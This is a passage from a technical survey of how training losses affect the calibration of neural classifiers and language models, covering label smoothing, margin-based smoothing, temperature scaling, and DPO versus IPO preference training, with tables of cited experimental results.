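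In *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured calibration. They represented the classes as equally spaced points on a sphere and converted the outputs into probabilities with a linear formula suited to squared loss, instead of a softmax. The table gives their results for two ResNets, then Hui and colleagues' results for a Wide ResNet, which also cover squentropy. Each cell shows accuracy, then ECE in percentage points.

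| Network and data | Cross-entropy | Squared loss | Squentropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2%, 2.8 | 95.0%, 1.0 | not tested |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.8%, 9.4 | 78.9%, 6.8 | not tested |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.7%, 17.9 | 76.5%, 12.7 | 77.5%, 10.9 |
| Wide ResNet, part of CIFAR-100 | 41.5%, 40.3 | 41.0%, 23.8 | 43.5%, 18.8 |

Squared loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all four comparisons. But training on only part of CIFAR-100 nearly doubled the ECE under squared loss, so a shortage of data can still worsen calibration when the target is finite.

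Squentropy does even better without a finite target, probably because it slows the growth of confidence. Suppose the right class has a logit of 5 and there are 99 wrong classes. If the squared term holds the wrong logits at 0, the softmax gives the right class a probability of 60%. Cross-entropy alone can push the wrong logits down to −5, which raises that probability to 99.6%. Training stops after a finite time, so slower growth leaves the model less confident. Squentropy was also better calibrated than cross-entropy on 83 of 121 tabular datasets, most of them small.

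Hu and colleagues' theory does not explain their experiments. They prove that squared loss with a weight penalty recovers the true probabilities in very wide networks as the data grow. They object to cross-entropy because a network with bounded scores cannot express near-certainty. If no score can exceed 4, for example, the logistic function cannot give a probability above 98.2%. Such a network would be underconfident about near-certain cases, but their cross-entropy networks were visibly overconfident.

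### Overconfidence when the loss has a finite minimum

Logistic regression can be overconfident even when no boundary separates the classes in the training data. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied data generated by a logistic model, so logistic regression was the right method, with many more examples than features. The labels were noisy, and the training loss reached its minimum at finite weights. They proved that, in the limit of large datasets with a fixed ratio of features to examples, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level between 50% and 100%. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples. It also appeared in a simulation with 100 features and 2,000 examples.

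An error in the direction of the weights can cause this overconfidence by itself. Suppose the true weight vector has length 2 and the fitted one has the same length but points 26 degrees away from it. When the model gives an input 90%, the true probability is about 85% on average, according to a formula derived by Bai and colleagues, because part of each high score comes from patterns peculiar to the training sample. Replacing logistic loss with a bounded-target loss would not fix this, since logistic loss already has its minimum at finite weights here. The effect is not universal. When Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic function with a different curve and changed the loss to match, the fitted model was underconfident at some levels.

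### When proper losses yield calibration

Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the rule that a model is perfectly calibrated when adjusting its predictions cannot lower its expected loss. For squared error, they consider adjustments to the predictions that vary smoothly, with the change to a prediction never varying faster than the prediction itself. The post-processing gap is the most that any such adjustment can reduce the expected loss. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest possible average of (label − prediction) × η(prediction), where η is any function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope no steeper than 1. This measure needs no bins. The two quantities satisfy

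(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

If no smooth adjustment can reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is therefore at most 0.01.

A deep network can make such adjustments with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues suggest that good training has usually made them already. But training makes only the adjustments that lower the training loss. In the example above at t = 1,000, dividing all the scores by 3.1 would cut the test cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.33. It would also raise the training cross-entropy from 0.001 to 0.105, so gradient descent scales the scores up instead.

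A weight penalty can narrow this difference between training and test loss. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, add a penalty of λ times the squared size of the fitted function to the training loss. For squared error, they prove that the smooth calibration error on the training set is at most

√(λ + optimisation error)

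where the optimisation error is how far training stops above the lowest possible penalised loss. With λ = 0.01 and perfect optimisation, the bound is 0.1. The bound for new data adds a term for the complexity of the functions that the model can represent and another that shrinks as the data grow. A large λ weakens the first part of the bound, while a small λ allows more complex functions, so the best penalty lies in between.

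The proof requires the model to be able to represent every smoothly adjusted function. Fujisawa and Futami study kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. The requirement holds for one common similarity measure, the Laplace kernel, when the input is a single number. It fails when there are several inputs, and for those cases they prove a weaker guarantee. Their results cover regularised logistic regression as well as squared loss, so calibration does not depend on choosing a bounded-target loss. The results do not cover deep networks.

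Stopping training early works much like a weight penalty. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) considers noisy labels and more features than examples, such as 2,000 features and 1,000 examples. Some boundary then separates the classes in the training set, even though none separates them in the whole population. The paper proves that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time approaches the true probabilities as the data grow. If gradient descent runs to convergence, the expected cross-entropy is unbounded and a fixed amount of calibration error remains.

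In many such problems accuracy suffers too. Any model that fits every noisy training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best achievable error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. The benefit of long training that Soudry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 is therefore not general. The ideal stopping time in Wu and colleagues' proof depends on the true weights, which a developer does not know, so the developer would have to choose when to stop by checking held-out data.

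### Why pretraining leaves probabilities well calibrated

Language-model pretraining minimises the same cross-entropy, yet Nakkiran and colleagues find that base models are well calibrated, even when confidence is measured for an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. The most likely reason is that base models are trained on a vast amount of varied text, most of it about once.

Suppose one word follows a certain kind of context 70% of the time and another follows it the other 30%. If every update uses new text, the conflicting continuations act like conflicting labels and give cross-entropy a finite target. Training moves the first word's logit towards a value 0.85 above the second's, which corresponds to the correct probability of 70%.

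Suppose a developer trains a large model for hundreds of epochs on a small dataset in which each context appears once, with a single continuation. The model can tell the contexts apart and memorise what follows each, so no example has a finite target and training keeps widening the margins. When the dataset is massive, by contrast, lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why older image classifiers were overconfident while many current models are not.

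Calibration of this kind means that the model's probabilities match the text, which may be wrong. If 30% of the relevant pages give the wrong date for an event, a model with perfectly calibrated next-word probabilities will give the wrong date 30% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the calibration of answers on only four datasets, and their theory predicts that calibration will fail in some settings.

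## Label smoothing as a finite target

Conflicting labels give cross-entropy a finite target, but most training sets hold only one label per example. Label smoothing adds the conflict artificially. It takes a share α of the probability in each label and spreads it equally over all K options, so the label becomes

right answer: 1 − α + α/K

each wrong answer: α/K

Training then minimises ordinary cross-entropy against this softened label. Developers first adopted label smoothing because it often improves accuracy. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) lists earlier results, including a speech recogniser whose word error rate fell from 8.9% to 7.0%, and shows that label smoothing also reduces overconfidence.

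### The gap that smoothing sets

Because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the label, the best gap between the right answer's logit and each wrong one is the logarithm of the ratio of their target probabilities:

gap = log((1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)) = log(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

With ten options and α = 0.1, the right answer's target is 0.91 and each wrong answer's is 0.01, so the logit gap that matches these targets is log 91, or about 4.51. For a fixed α, the gap grows with the number of options.

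| Options K | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.9001 | 0.0001 | 9.11 |
| 128,000 | 0.9000 | 0.0000008 | 13.96 |

The last row has a vocabulary size typical of a language model. The target gives the right token a probability of about 90%, which makes it more than a million times as likely as any other single token. If a model hits this target exactly on a multiple-choice question, and an evaluator rescales the probabilities of the letters A to D to sum to 1, the model's confidence in the right answer is 99.9997%.

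The other 10% of the probability is spread over 127,999 tokens, nearly all of which make no sense in context. If a model matched this target at every position, sampling from it at temperature 1 would produce an arbitrary token about once every ten tokens. Uniform smoothing therefore doesn't reflect real uncertainty about the next word, which is usually between a few plausible alternatives.

Smoothing also shifts the target when labels disagree. If a share p of the labels favours an answer, the best prediction is (1 − α)p + α/K instead of p. With two options, α = 0.1 and 80% agreement, that is 77%. If three annotators all agree on such a question, the target is 95%, which is better than 100% but still 15 points too high. A developer who knows α could undo the shift by subtracting α/K from the prediction and dividing by 1 − α, so smoothing would lose no information in a model that fitted its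 targets perfectly.

### Pulling to a point or stopping at a ceiling

The smoothed loss can be rearranged as

cross-entropy + (α/K) × sum over wrong answers of (right answer's logit − wrong answer's logit)

With two options and a margin of m, the label-smoothed loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) + (α/2) × m. The first term, cross-entropy, pushes the margin up less strongly as the margin grows, while the second pushes it down with constant strength. When α = 0.1, the two balance at a margin of 2.94.

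Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, reach a similar result using distances from the model's highest logit, whether or not it belongs to the right answer. They object that the penalty pulls every distance towards zero, where all options are equally likely, however small the distance already is. Their margin-based label smoothing penalises only the part of each distance above a threshold M:

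cross-entropy + λ × sum over options of max(0, highest logit − option's logit − M)

They fixed λ at 0.1 and chose M on held-out data, which gave 6 or 10 depending on the dataset. The table compares the losses for two options, with α = 0.1 for smoothing and M = 6 for the margin-based version.

| Margin | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Margin-based smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
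| 2 | 0.127 | 0.227 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.199 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.218 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.302 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

If all the labels agree, both smoothed losses have a single finite minimum, because cross-entropy pushes the margin up until it reaches the threshold. The two losses differ when labels conflict. With 80% agreement, the best margin under cross-entropy is 1.39, well below the threshold of 6, so the margin-based loss leaves the prediction at the correct 80%. It distorts only probabilities above 99.75%, which corresponds to a margin of 6. Hinge loss sets a minimum margin instead of a maximum.

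In Liu and colleagues' experiments, limiting the gaps between logits gave better calibration than constantly pushing those gaps toward zero, and accuracy changed little. The table gives ECE in percentage points, with α = 0.05 for label smoothing.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Margin-based smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.85 | 2.79 | 1.16 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 3.73 | 3.17 | 1.64 |
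| Photographs of 200 bird species | 6.75 | 5.16 | 2.78 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 22.75 | 8.07 | 5.40 |

Label smoothing did not always improve calibration. It raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of one semantic segmentation network from 8.26 to 9.35.

The size of the target also affected calibration. On Tiny-ImageNet, raising α from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the ECE of label smoothing from 3.17 to 6.53, and at 0.3 it was 18.04. The error at high rates is almost certainly underconfidence, since accuracy stayed between 65% and 66% while the targets fell. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 20 in the margin-based loss would allow a confidence of 99.999998%, yet it reduced the ECE from 5.85 to 3.05. A threshold this high can help because cross-entropy produces some logit gaps that exceed it.

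These results also show that a model's confidence on new data can be far from its training target. With α = 0.05, the target for the right class on Tiny-ImageNet is 95%, about 30 points above the network's accuracy, but the ECE was only 3.17. Müller and colleagues explained this by plotting the internal representations of a CIFAR-100 network. Smoothing packed the training images of each class into a tight cluster, while new images spread towards the other classes and received a wide range of confidences. A developer therefore can't calculate the best α from the expected accuracy and has to find it by trial.

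### Smoothing in language-model fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is a natural place to try smoothing because its datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining and usually give one answer per prompt. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) first compared open models before and after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers), using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The tuned models were visibly more overconfident, even though their developers had used different tuning datasets.

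They then tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, both without smoothing and with smoothing at α = 0.1. Each cell shows the MMLU ECE in percentage points, first without smoothing and then with it.

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

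Smoothing changed MMLU accuracy by at most 1.1 points. It lowered the ECE in every comparison on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy.

Huang, Lu and Zeng suggest that instruction tuning harms calibration by making a model's internal features less diverse. They cite a theorem whose upper bound on calibration error rises as the features become more redundant. But the error itself need not rise with the bound, and growing margins on a small dataset would explain the same results. Later training stages can also worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists preference training as a cause, alongside supervised fine-tuning.

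### Why smoothing helps some small models less

Label smoothing clearly improved calibration in the LLaMA3 model with 8 billion parameters, but helped less at 3 billion and less still at 1 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng propose that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot become very confident, so smoothing has no overconfidence to correct.

Their argument starts from how a language model computes logits. It multiplies a hidden vector of D numbers by a matrix with one column per token. The length of the resulting logit vector is at most ρ√D, where ρ is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector, times the largest possible entry in the hidden vector. Within that length, the most confident prediction has one high logit and all the others equal, with a gap of about ρ√D. The highest possible probability for one token is then

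1 / (1 + (vocabulary size − 1) × exp(−gap))

If the gap cannot exceed 12, for example, the limit is 84% with a vocabulary of 32,000 and only 56% with 128,000.

This shows that a limit exists, but it may be too high to matter. Giving one token 90% probability in a vocabulary of 128,000 requires a logit gap of 13.96. With D = 2,048, the size of the smaller models in the comparison, √D is about 45, so the limit prevents 90% confidence only if ρ is below 0.31.

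Gemma2-2B is also an awkward case because it was the most overconfident of the three models and gained the most from smoothing, despite having a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to softcapping, which squeezes large logits into a fixed range. But that reduces the largest possible gap between logits, which by their own formula should make overconfidence harder. The results more directly support the claim that smoothing helps most where a model is most overconfident. How much the hidden size contributes to that is uncertain.

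Smoothing also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. Efficient implementations of cross-entropy avoid storing the logits of the wrong tokens, but the smoothing term depends on all of them. For a batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma2-2B's vocabulary, a standard implementation of the smoothed loss used 28,000 MB. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote an implementation that processes the logits in blocks and uses 1,164 MB.

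### The multilingual follow-up

Some of the same researchers extended the experiment to other languages in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They tested tuned models on translated exam questions in 42 languages (GlobalMMLU) and 29 languages (MMLU-ProX). The table gives average ECE in percentage points for models tuned on OpenHermes.

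| Model and test | Before tuning | Tuned, no smoothing | Tuned, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, GlobalMMLU | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B, GlobalMMLU | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GlobalMMLU | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemma2-2B, MMLU-ProX | 4.0 | 17.1 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-ProX | 15.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-ProX | 14.3 | 15.9 | 15.3 |

Tuning could raise confidence even in languages absent from the tuning data. On questions in Yoruba, the models became more confident without becoming more accurate, and smoothing reduced the effect. The results were weaker on MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question, where smoothing barely helped Llama and ordinary tuning improved Mistral's calibration.

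Smoothing probably produces these gains by slowing the growth of confidence, since the finite target itself can't account for them. The evaluation rescales each model's probabilities over the answer options, so a model that matched its smoothed targets exactly would have a rescaled confidence above 99.99%, which would be grossly overconfident given accuracy on GlobalMMLU between 37% and 44%. Once the right token's probability passes 90%, smoothed training lowers its logit, while ordinary cross-entropy continues to raise it. A short fine-tuning run probably ends long before the model has moved the remaining probability from plausible alternatives to the rest of the vocabulary.

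### Lost similarities between wrong answers

A classifier's probabilities for wrong answers can be informative. Given a photograph of a toy poodle, a classifier should assign more probability to "miniature poodle" than to "tench", a kind of fish, but label smoothing sets the same target for both. Müller and colleagues found that networks trained with hard labels placed images along a continuum between the poodles and the tench, and that smoothing virtually erased this continuum.

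The loss matters in distillation, where developers train a small "student" model to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's probabilities. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had a test error of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. When Müller and colleagues replaced dropout, one of the teacher's regularisers, with label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59% but its student's rose to 0.91%. Because they removed dropout as well as adding smoothing, this test can't isolate the effect of smoothing, but the result was similar on CIFAR-10. There, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels without a teacher, and sometimes did worse.

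*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) replies that smoothing's tighter clusters also have an advantage, because packing each class together moves similar classes further apart and makes them easier to distinguish. This may help a student separate the two poodles, but it does not restore the information that they resemble each other.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

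Many systems use confidence to decide when to abstain, for example by passing a doubtful scan to a doctor. This requires right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones, which a low ECE does not guarantee. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing consistently worsened this ranking in image classification and pixel labelling, and that stronger smoothing worsened it more. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, had already found the same problem in image classifiers.

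Xia and colleagues compare the gradients of the smoothed and ordinary losses to explain why label smoothing can worsen the ranking of predictions by confidence. With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing adds a downward push of 0.09 to the highest logit when the prediction is right and an upward push of 0.01 when it is wrong. Of two equally confident predictions, training therefore suppresses the highest logit more for the one that is more likely to be right. Smoothing would preserve the ranking in a model that fit all its data equally well, but real models fit some kinds of input better than others.

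Xia and colleagues tested the effect on poorly fitted inputs using a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes. Each network classified only the 10% of images on which it was most confident, a total of 9,088. The network trained with ordinary cross-entropy made 168 errors, while the smoothed networks made 470 at α = 0.1 and 905 at α = 0.3. On ImageNet alone, the smoothed networks could classify almost no images with an error rate of at most 1%.

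Logit normalisation, applied after training, largely repairs the ranking. It subtracts the average logit, divides the logits by a measure of their size and uses the highest value as the confidence score. This works because, at the same softmax probability, a smoothed network's wrong answers tend to have higher top logits than its right ones. The logits therefore still contain information that is lost in the softmax. The method needs held-out data to choose the measure of size, and it produces a ranking score, not a probability.

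### Smoothing against temperature scaling

A developer who uses temperature scaling may not need label smoothing. Müller and colleagues compared the two and reported slightly lower ECE with scaling.

| Task | Untreated | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| English–German translation | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

A developer could also use both smoothing and scaling, but Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found that smoothing reduces what scaling can achieve. They chose the smoothing rate with the lowest ECE on the test data, which favours smoothing. The smoothed networks were much better calibrated than ordinary ones before scaling, but after scaling the ordinary ones were better on three datasets and practically tied on the fourth.

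| Data | Cross-entropy, before → after | Label smoothing, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 |

Their explanation is that smoothing hides which examples are hard. For each training image, they recorded the point in training after which the network always classified it correctly, and treated images learned late as hard. With ordinary cross-entropy, the highest logits of easy and hard images covered a wide range. Smoothing narrowed that range, and temperature scaling cannot separate the easy images from the hard ones again because it applies a single temperature to all of them. They also designed a loss that increases overconfidence, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it gave a lower ECE after temperature scaling than cross-entropy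 did.

A finite target can avoid this drawback if it acts as a ceiling. On the bird photographs, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE after scaling of 2.00 for cross-entropy, 3.05 for label smoothing and 1.72 for margin-based smoothing. On 20 Newsgroups, the figures were 3.01, 3.69 and 2.09. They state that their loss without scaling beats cross-entropy with scaling in every case, but they report unscaled ECEs of 2.78 and 5.40 for their loss on these datasets, both worse than scaled cross-entropy.

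Smoothing still has some practical advantages over temperature scaling, which needs labelled held-out data and, as Liu and colleagues note, works poorly when the data change after the fit. In translation, Müller and colleagues found that raising the temperature of an ordinary model slightly improved its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, but never to the level of a smoothed model. However, the smoothed model was worse at predicting the reference translations at every temperature they tried.

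### One rate for certain and doubtful labels

Suppose a classifier with ten options answers two equally large groups of questions. It gets all of the first group right and 82% of the second. Smoothing at α = 0.1 gives it 91% confidence on every question. Its average accuracy is also 91%, so its ECE is zero, even though it is underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second. Wang, Feng and Zhang conclude that smoothing works largely by matching average confidence to average accuracy. The best smoothing rate therefore varied between datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it fell as they added training data and accuracy rose. Developers can also smooth preference labels, where the same difficulty arises.

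One remedy is to smooth only some of the labels. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, divided fine-tuning questions into those a language model could already answer and those new to it. When they tuned Llama3-8B on familiar questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps but confidence kept climbing, as margin growth predicts for examples that the model already gets right. On new questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Deleting a quarter of the familiar questions was not a reliable cure, since it improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

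The CogCalib method instead applies smoothing only to familiar examples, which it identifies by their low loss. It updates the loss cut-off as the model learns. The table shows accuracy, then ECE in percentage points, for Llama3-8B on three question sets.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.8%, 11.2 | 81.4%, 16.5 | 90.1%, 9.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 84.8%, 9.9 | 81.4%, 12.3 | 90.1%, 7.7 |
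| Selective label smoothing | 85.6%, 2.5 | 81.6%, 4.8 | 90.2%, 2.0 |
| Selective margin-based smoothing | 86.2%, 3.7 | 81.7%, 4.2 | 89.6%, 2.4 |

Smoothing all the examples, or a random selection of the same size, reduced accuracy. The ceiling had no consistent advantage over the constant pull here, perhaps because CogCalib already exempts examples where the pull would do harm. Selective smoothing also improved calibration on unfamiliar subjects. On MMLU questions about culture, a model tuned on OpenBookQA had an ECE of 17.6 without treatment, 16.7 with temperature scaling and 10.3 with selective smoothing.

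The comparison probably understates how well temperature scaling works. A single temperature is enough to bring average confidence close to average accuracy on data similar to the data used to fit it, so an ECE of 9.9 on OpenBookQA suggests that the temperature was a poor fit. The improvement over ordinary fine-tuning does not depend on the temperature-scaling baseline.

Another remedy is to let the softened label vary from token to token. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) put the correct response in the prompt of a copy of the model, then use that copy's next-token probabilities as training targets. The target can then be close to 100% where only one word fits and lower where several do, with the rest going to plausible words instead of the whole vocabulary. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised average accuracy across four tasks from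 68.9% to 70.7% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 70.5% to 71.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the gains to the probability preserved on plausible alternatives, not to smoothing as such. They evaluated accuracy on new tasks and retention of old abilities, so their results do not establish that such targets also improve calibration.

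## The case for finite targets in preference training

In preference training, the options are whole responses, and the DPO and IPO losses act on the log-ratio gap, a difference of natural logarithms measured in nats. A gap of 1 nat multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 2.7, and a gap of 5 nats multiplies them by 148. The argument for IPO is that DPO's lack of a finite target becomes a practical problem with preference data, and several experiments have since tested this claim.

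### One gap, three losses

Tang and colleagues' framework, generalised preference optimisation (GPO), takes a classification loss and replaces the margin with β times the log-ratio gap, written g below. Any convex loss works if it slopes downwards at zero, so that training starts by moving the gap in the right direction.

| Method | Classification loss | Loss for a gap g | Lowest at, if β = 0.1 |
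|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | log(1 + exp(−βg)) | no finite gap |
| SLiC | Hinge | max(0, 1 − βg) | any gap of 10 nats or more |
| IPO | Squared | (βg − 1)² | a gap of exactly 10 nats |

The table shows a simplified version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the original loss, in which the gap is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, with no reference model. A second term rewards the model for keeping the preferred response likely, which stops it from drifting too far. Exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage loss had no counterpart in preference training, so GPO yields new methods for these.

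While gaps are small, the methods are hard to tell apart. Tang and colleagues expand a smooth loss f around a gap of zero:

average loss ≈ f(0) + f′(0) × β × (average gap) + ½ × f″(0) × β² × (average squared gap)

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the middle term falls as gaps widen, while the last term penalises gaps far from zero. The formula is exact for squared loss. For logistic loss, f′(0) is −1/2 and f″(0) is 1/4, and the approximation is lowest at a gap of 2/β. At β = 0.1, DPO therefore starts out much like a squared loss with a target of 20 nats. The approximation fails as the gap approaches that size, and DPO keeps widening the gap beyond the point where a squared loss would stop.

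### How IPO gets its target

Azar and colleagues begin with an objective that covers both methods. Let p(y, y′) be the share of annotators who prefer response y to response y′. Training should maximise

average of Ψ(p(y, y′)) − τ × KL(trained model, reference model)

where the trained model writes y, and y′ comes from whatever source supplied the responses in the dataset. The function Ψ can be any that never decreases, and τ sets the price of moving away from the reference model, as β does in DPO.

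This is the same kind of objective as the reward objective in the background section, so it has the same kind of solution. Let G(y) be the average of Ψ(p(y, y′)) over y′. The best model gives y a probability proportional to ref(y) × exp(G(y)/τ). For any two responses, the normalising constant cancels and

best gap = (G(y₁) − G(y₂)) / τ

If Ψ(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, G is the reward plus a constant, and the solution is the same as DPO's. This Ψ has no upper limit. Raising a response's preference rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to Ψ, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90% does.

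IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, which gives the method its name. G(y) is then the average rate at which annotators prefer y to other responses. This rate lies between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1/τ.

Developers don't know these rates and have only the labels. Let I be 1 if the annotator preferred y to y′, and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues prove that minimising the average of (g(y, y′) − I/τ)² leads to the same solution, provided that both responses in each pair come independently from the same source. Each labelled pair enters this average twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the target is 1/τ. In the reverse order, the gap changes sign and the target is 0. The loss for the pair is therefore

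½ × [(g − 1/τ)² + g²] = (g − 1/(2τ))² + a constant

IPO thus pulls every gap towards 1/(2τ), or 5 nats when τ = 0.1. Tang and colleagues scale the squared loss in GPO differently, with a target of 1/β, so β = 0.2 in GPO gives the same target as τ = 0.1 in IPO.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the reference model gives two responses, A and B, equal probability, and a share p of annotators prefers A. DPO's loss is lowest when the log-probability of A exceeds that of B by log(p/(1 − p))/β, and IPO's is lowest when the difference is (p − 0.5)/τ. The table sets β and τ to 0.1.

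| Share preferring A | DPO gap | DPO probability of A | IPO gap | IPO probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.983 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 0.999999 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | 4.9 | 0.993 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |

At 80% agreement, DPO's target is finite but extreme. It favours A by odds of 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, even though one annotator in five prefers B. The division by β, which multiplies the log-odds of the annotators' choice by ten, matters much more here than whether the target is finite. With β = 1, the target probability of A would be exactly 80%.

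IPO's targets can be extreme too. At τ = 0.01, its target for a unanimous pair is 50 nats, wider than DPO's gap for 99% agreement in the table. But IPO's targets always have a finite limit, which τ sets. If the population splits 80 to 20 on a pair but the data contain only one label for it, IPO's target at τ = 0.1 rises from 3 nats to 5, while DPO's rises from 13.9 to infinity.

The final probabilities depend on the reference model as well as the gap, so limiting the gap does not by itself limit the probabilities. If the reference model made A a thousand times less likely than B, a gap of 5 nats would raise A's share of their combined probability to only 13%.

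### Bandit examples

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on bandit problems, which have no prompts and only a handful of possible responses. Their main example has three responses, A, B and C, and one label for each pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. The reference model is uniform, and the trained model consists of three adjustable logits. After 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every value of τ they tried. With IPO, the model stayed closer to uniform as τ rose.

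On this dataset, IPO can't make all three gaps equal 1/(2τ), because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. Its loss is lowest when the two smaller gaps are 1/(3τ) each. With τ = 1, the probabilities are 45%, 32% and 23%. With τ = 0.1, they are 96%, 3.4% and 0.1%, so even IPO nearly eliminates C on the basis of two labels.

Such an ordering is weak evidence of quality. If annotators had tossed a coin for each choice, three labels would still have produced a consistent ranking 75% of the time, and in those cases DPO would have converged on the top-ranked response.

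In another example, DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero whatever the value of τ, while under IPO τ limits the reduction. Azar and colleagues consider this case much more common in real data, where there are far more possible responses than labels. For example, if every response appears in only one pair, half of them never win.

The last example from Azar and colleagues, which uses four responses with known preference rates, is less convincing. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth more often than not. They report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth response and DPO favours the first, because of the 99% win rate. However, if the data contain every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit must rank responses by their average win rate. The fourth response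 has the highest average, 69% against 50% for the first (counting a tie with itself as half a win), so DPO should have favoured it too. The discrepancy may come from how they sampled the comparisons.

### From single labels to worse behaviour

These examples show what happens at the optimum of each loss. To conclude that developers of language models should prefer a finite target, one needs a longer argument:

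1. Most preference pairs carry one label, so the observed preferences look certain.
2. On such data, DPO has no finite optimum.
3. Real training goes far enough for this to matter.
4. The wider gap makes the model behave worse.

The claim about labels is mostly right. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority of datasets use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice. In the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, the rater is GPT-4. For vote shares, Chen and colleagues used a small validation set with four raters per pair. Some of those votes were unanimous, which made DPO's optimal gap infinite, so they added 0.001 to the losing side's share. At β = 0.1, the optimal gap is then 69 nats, but it would have been 92 if they had added 0.0001.

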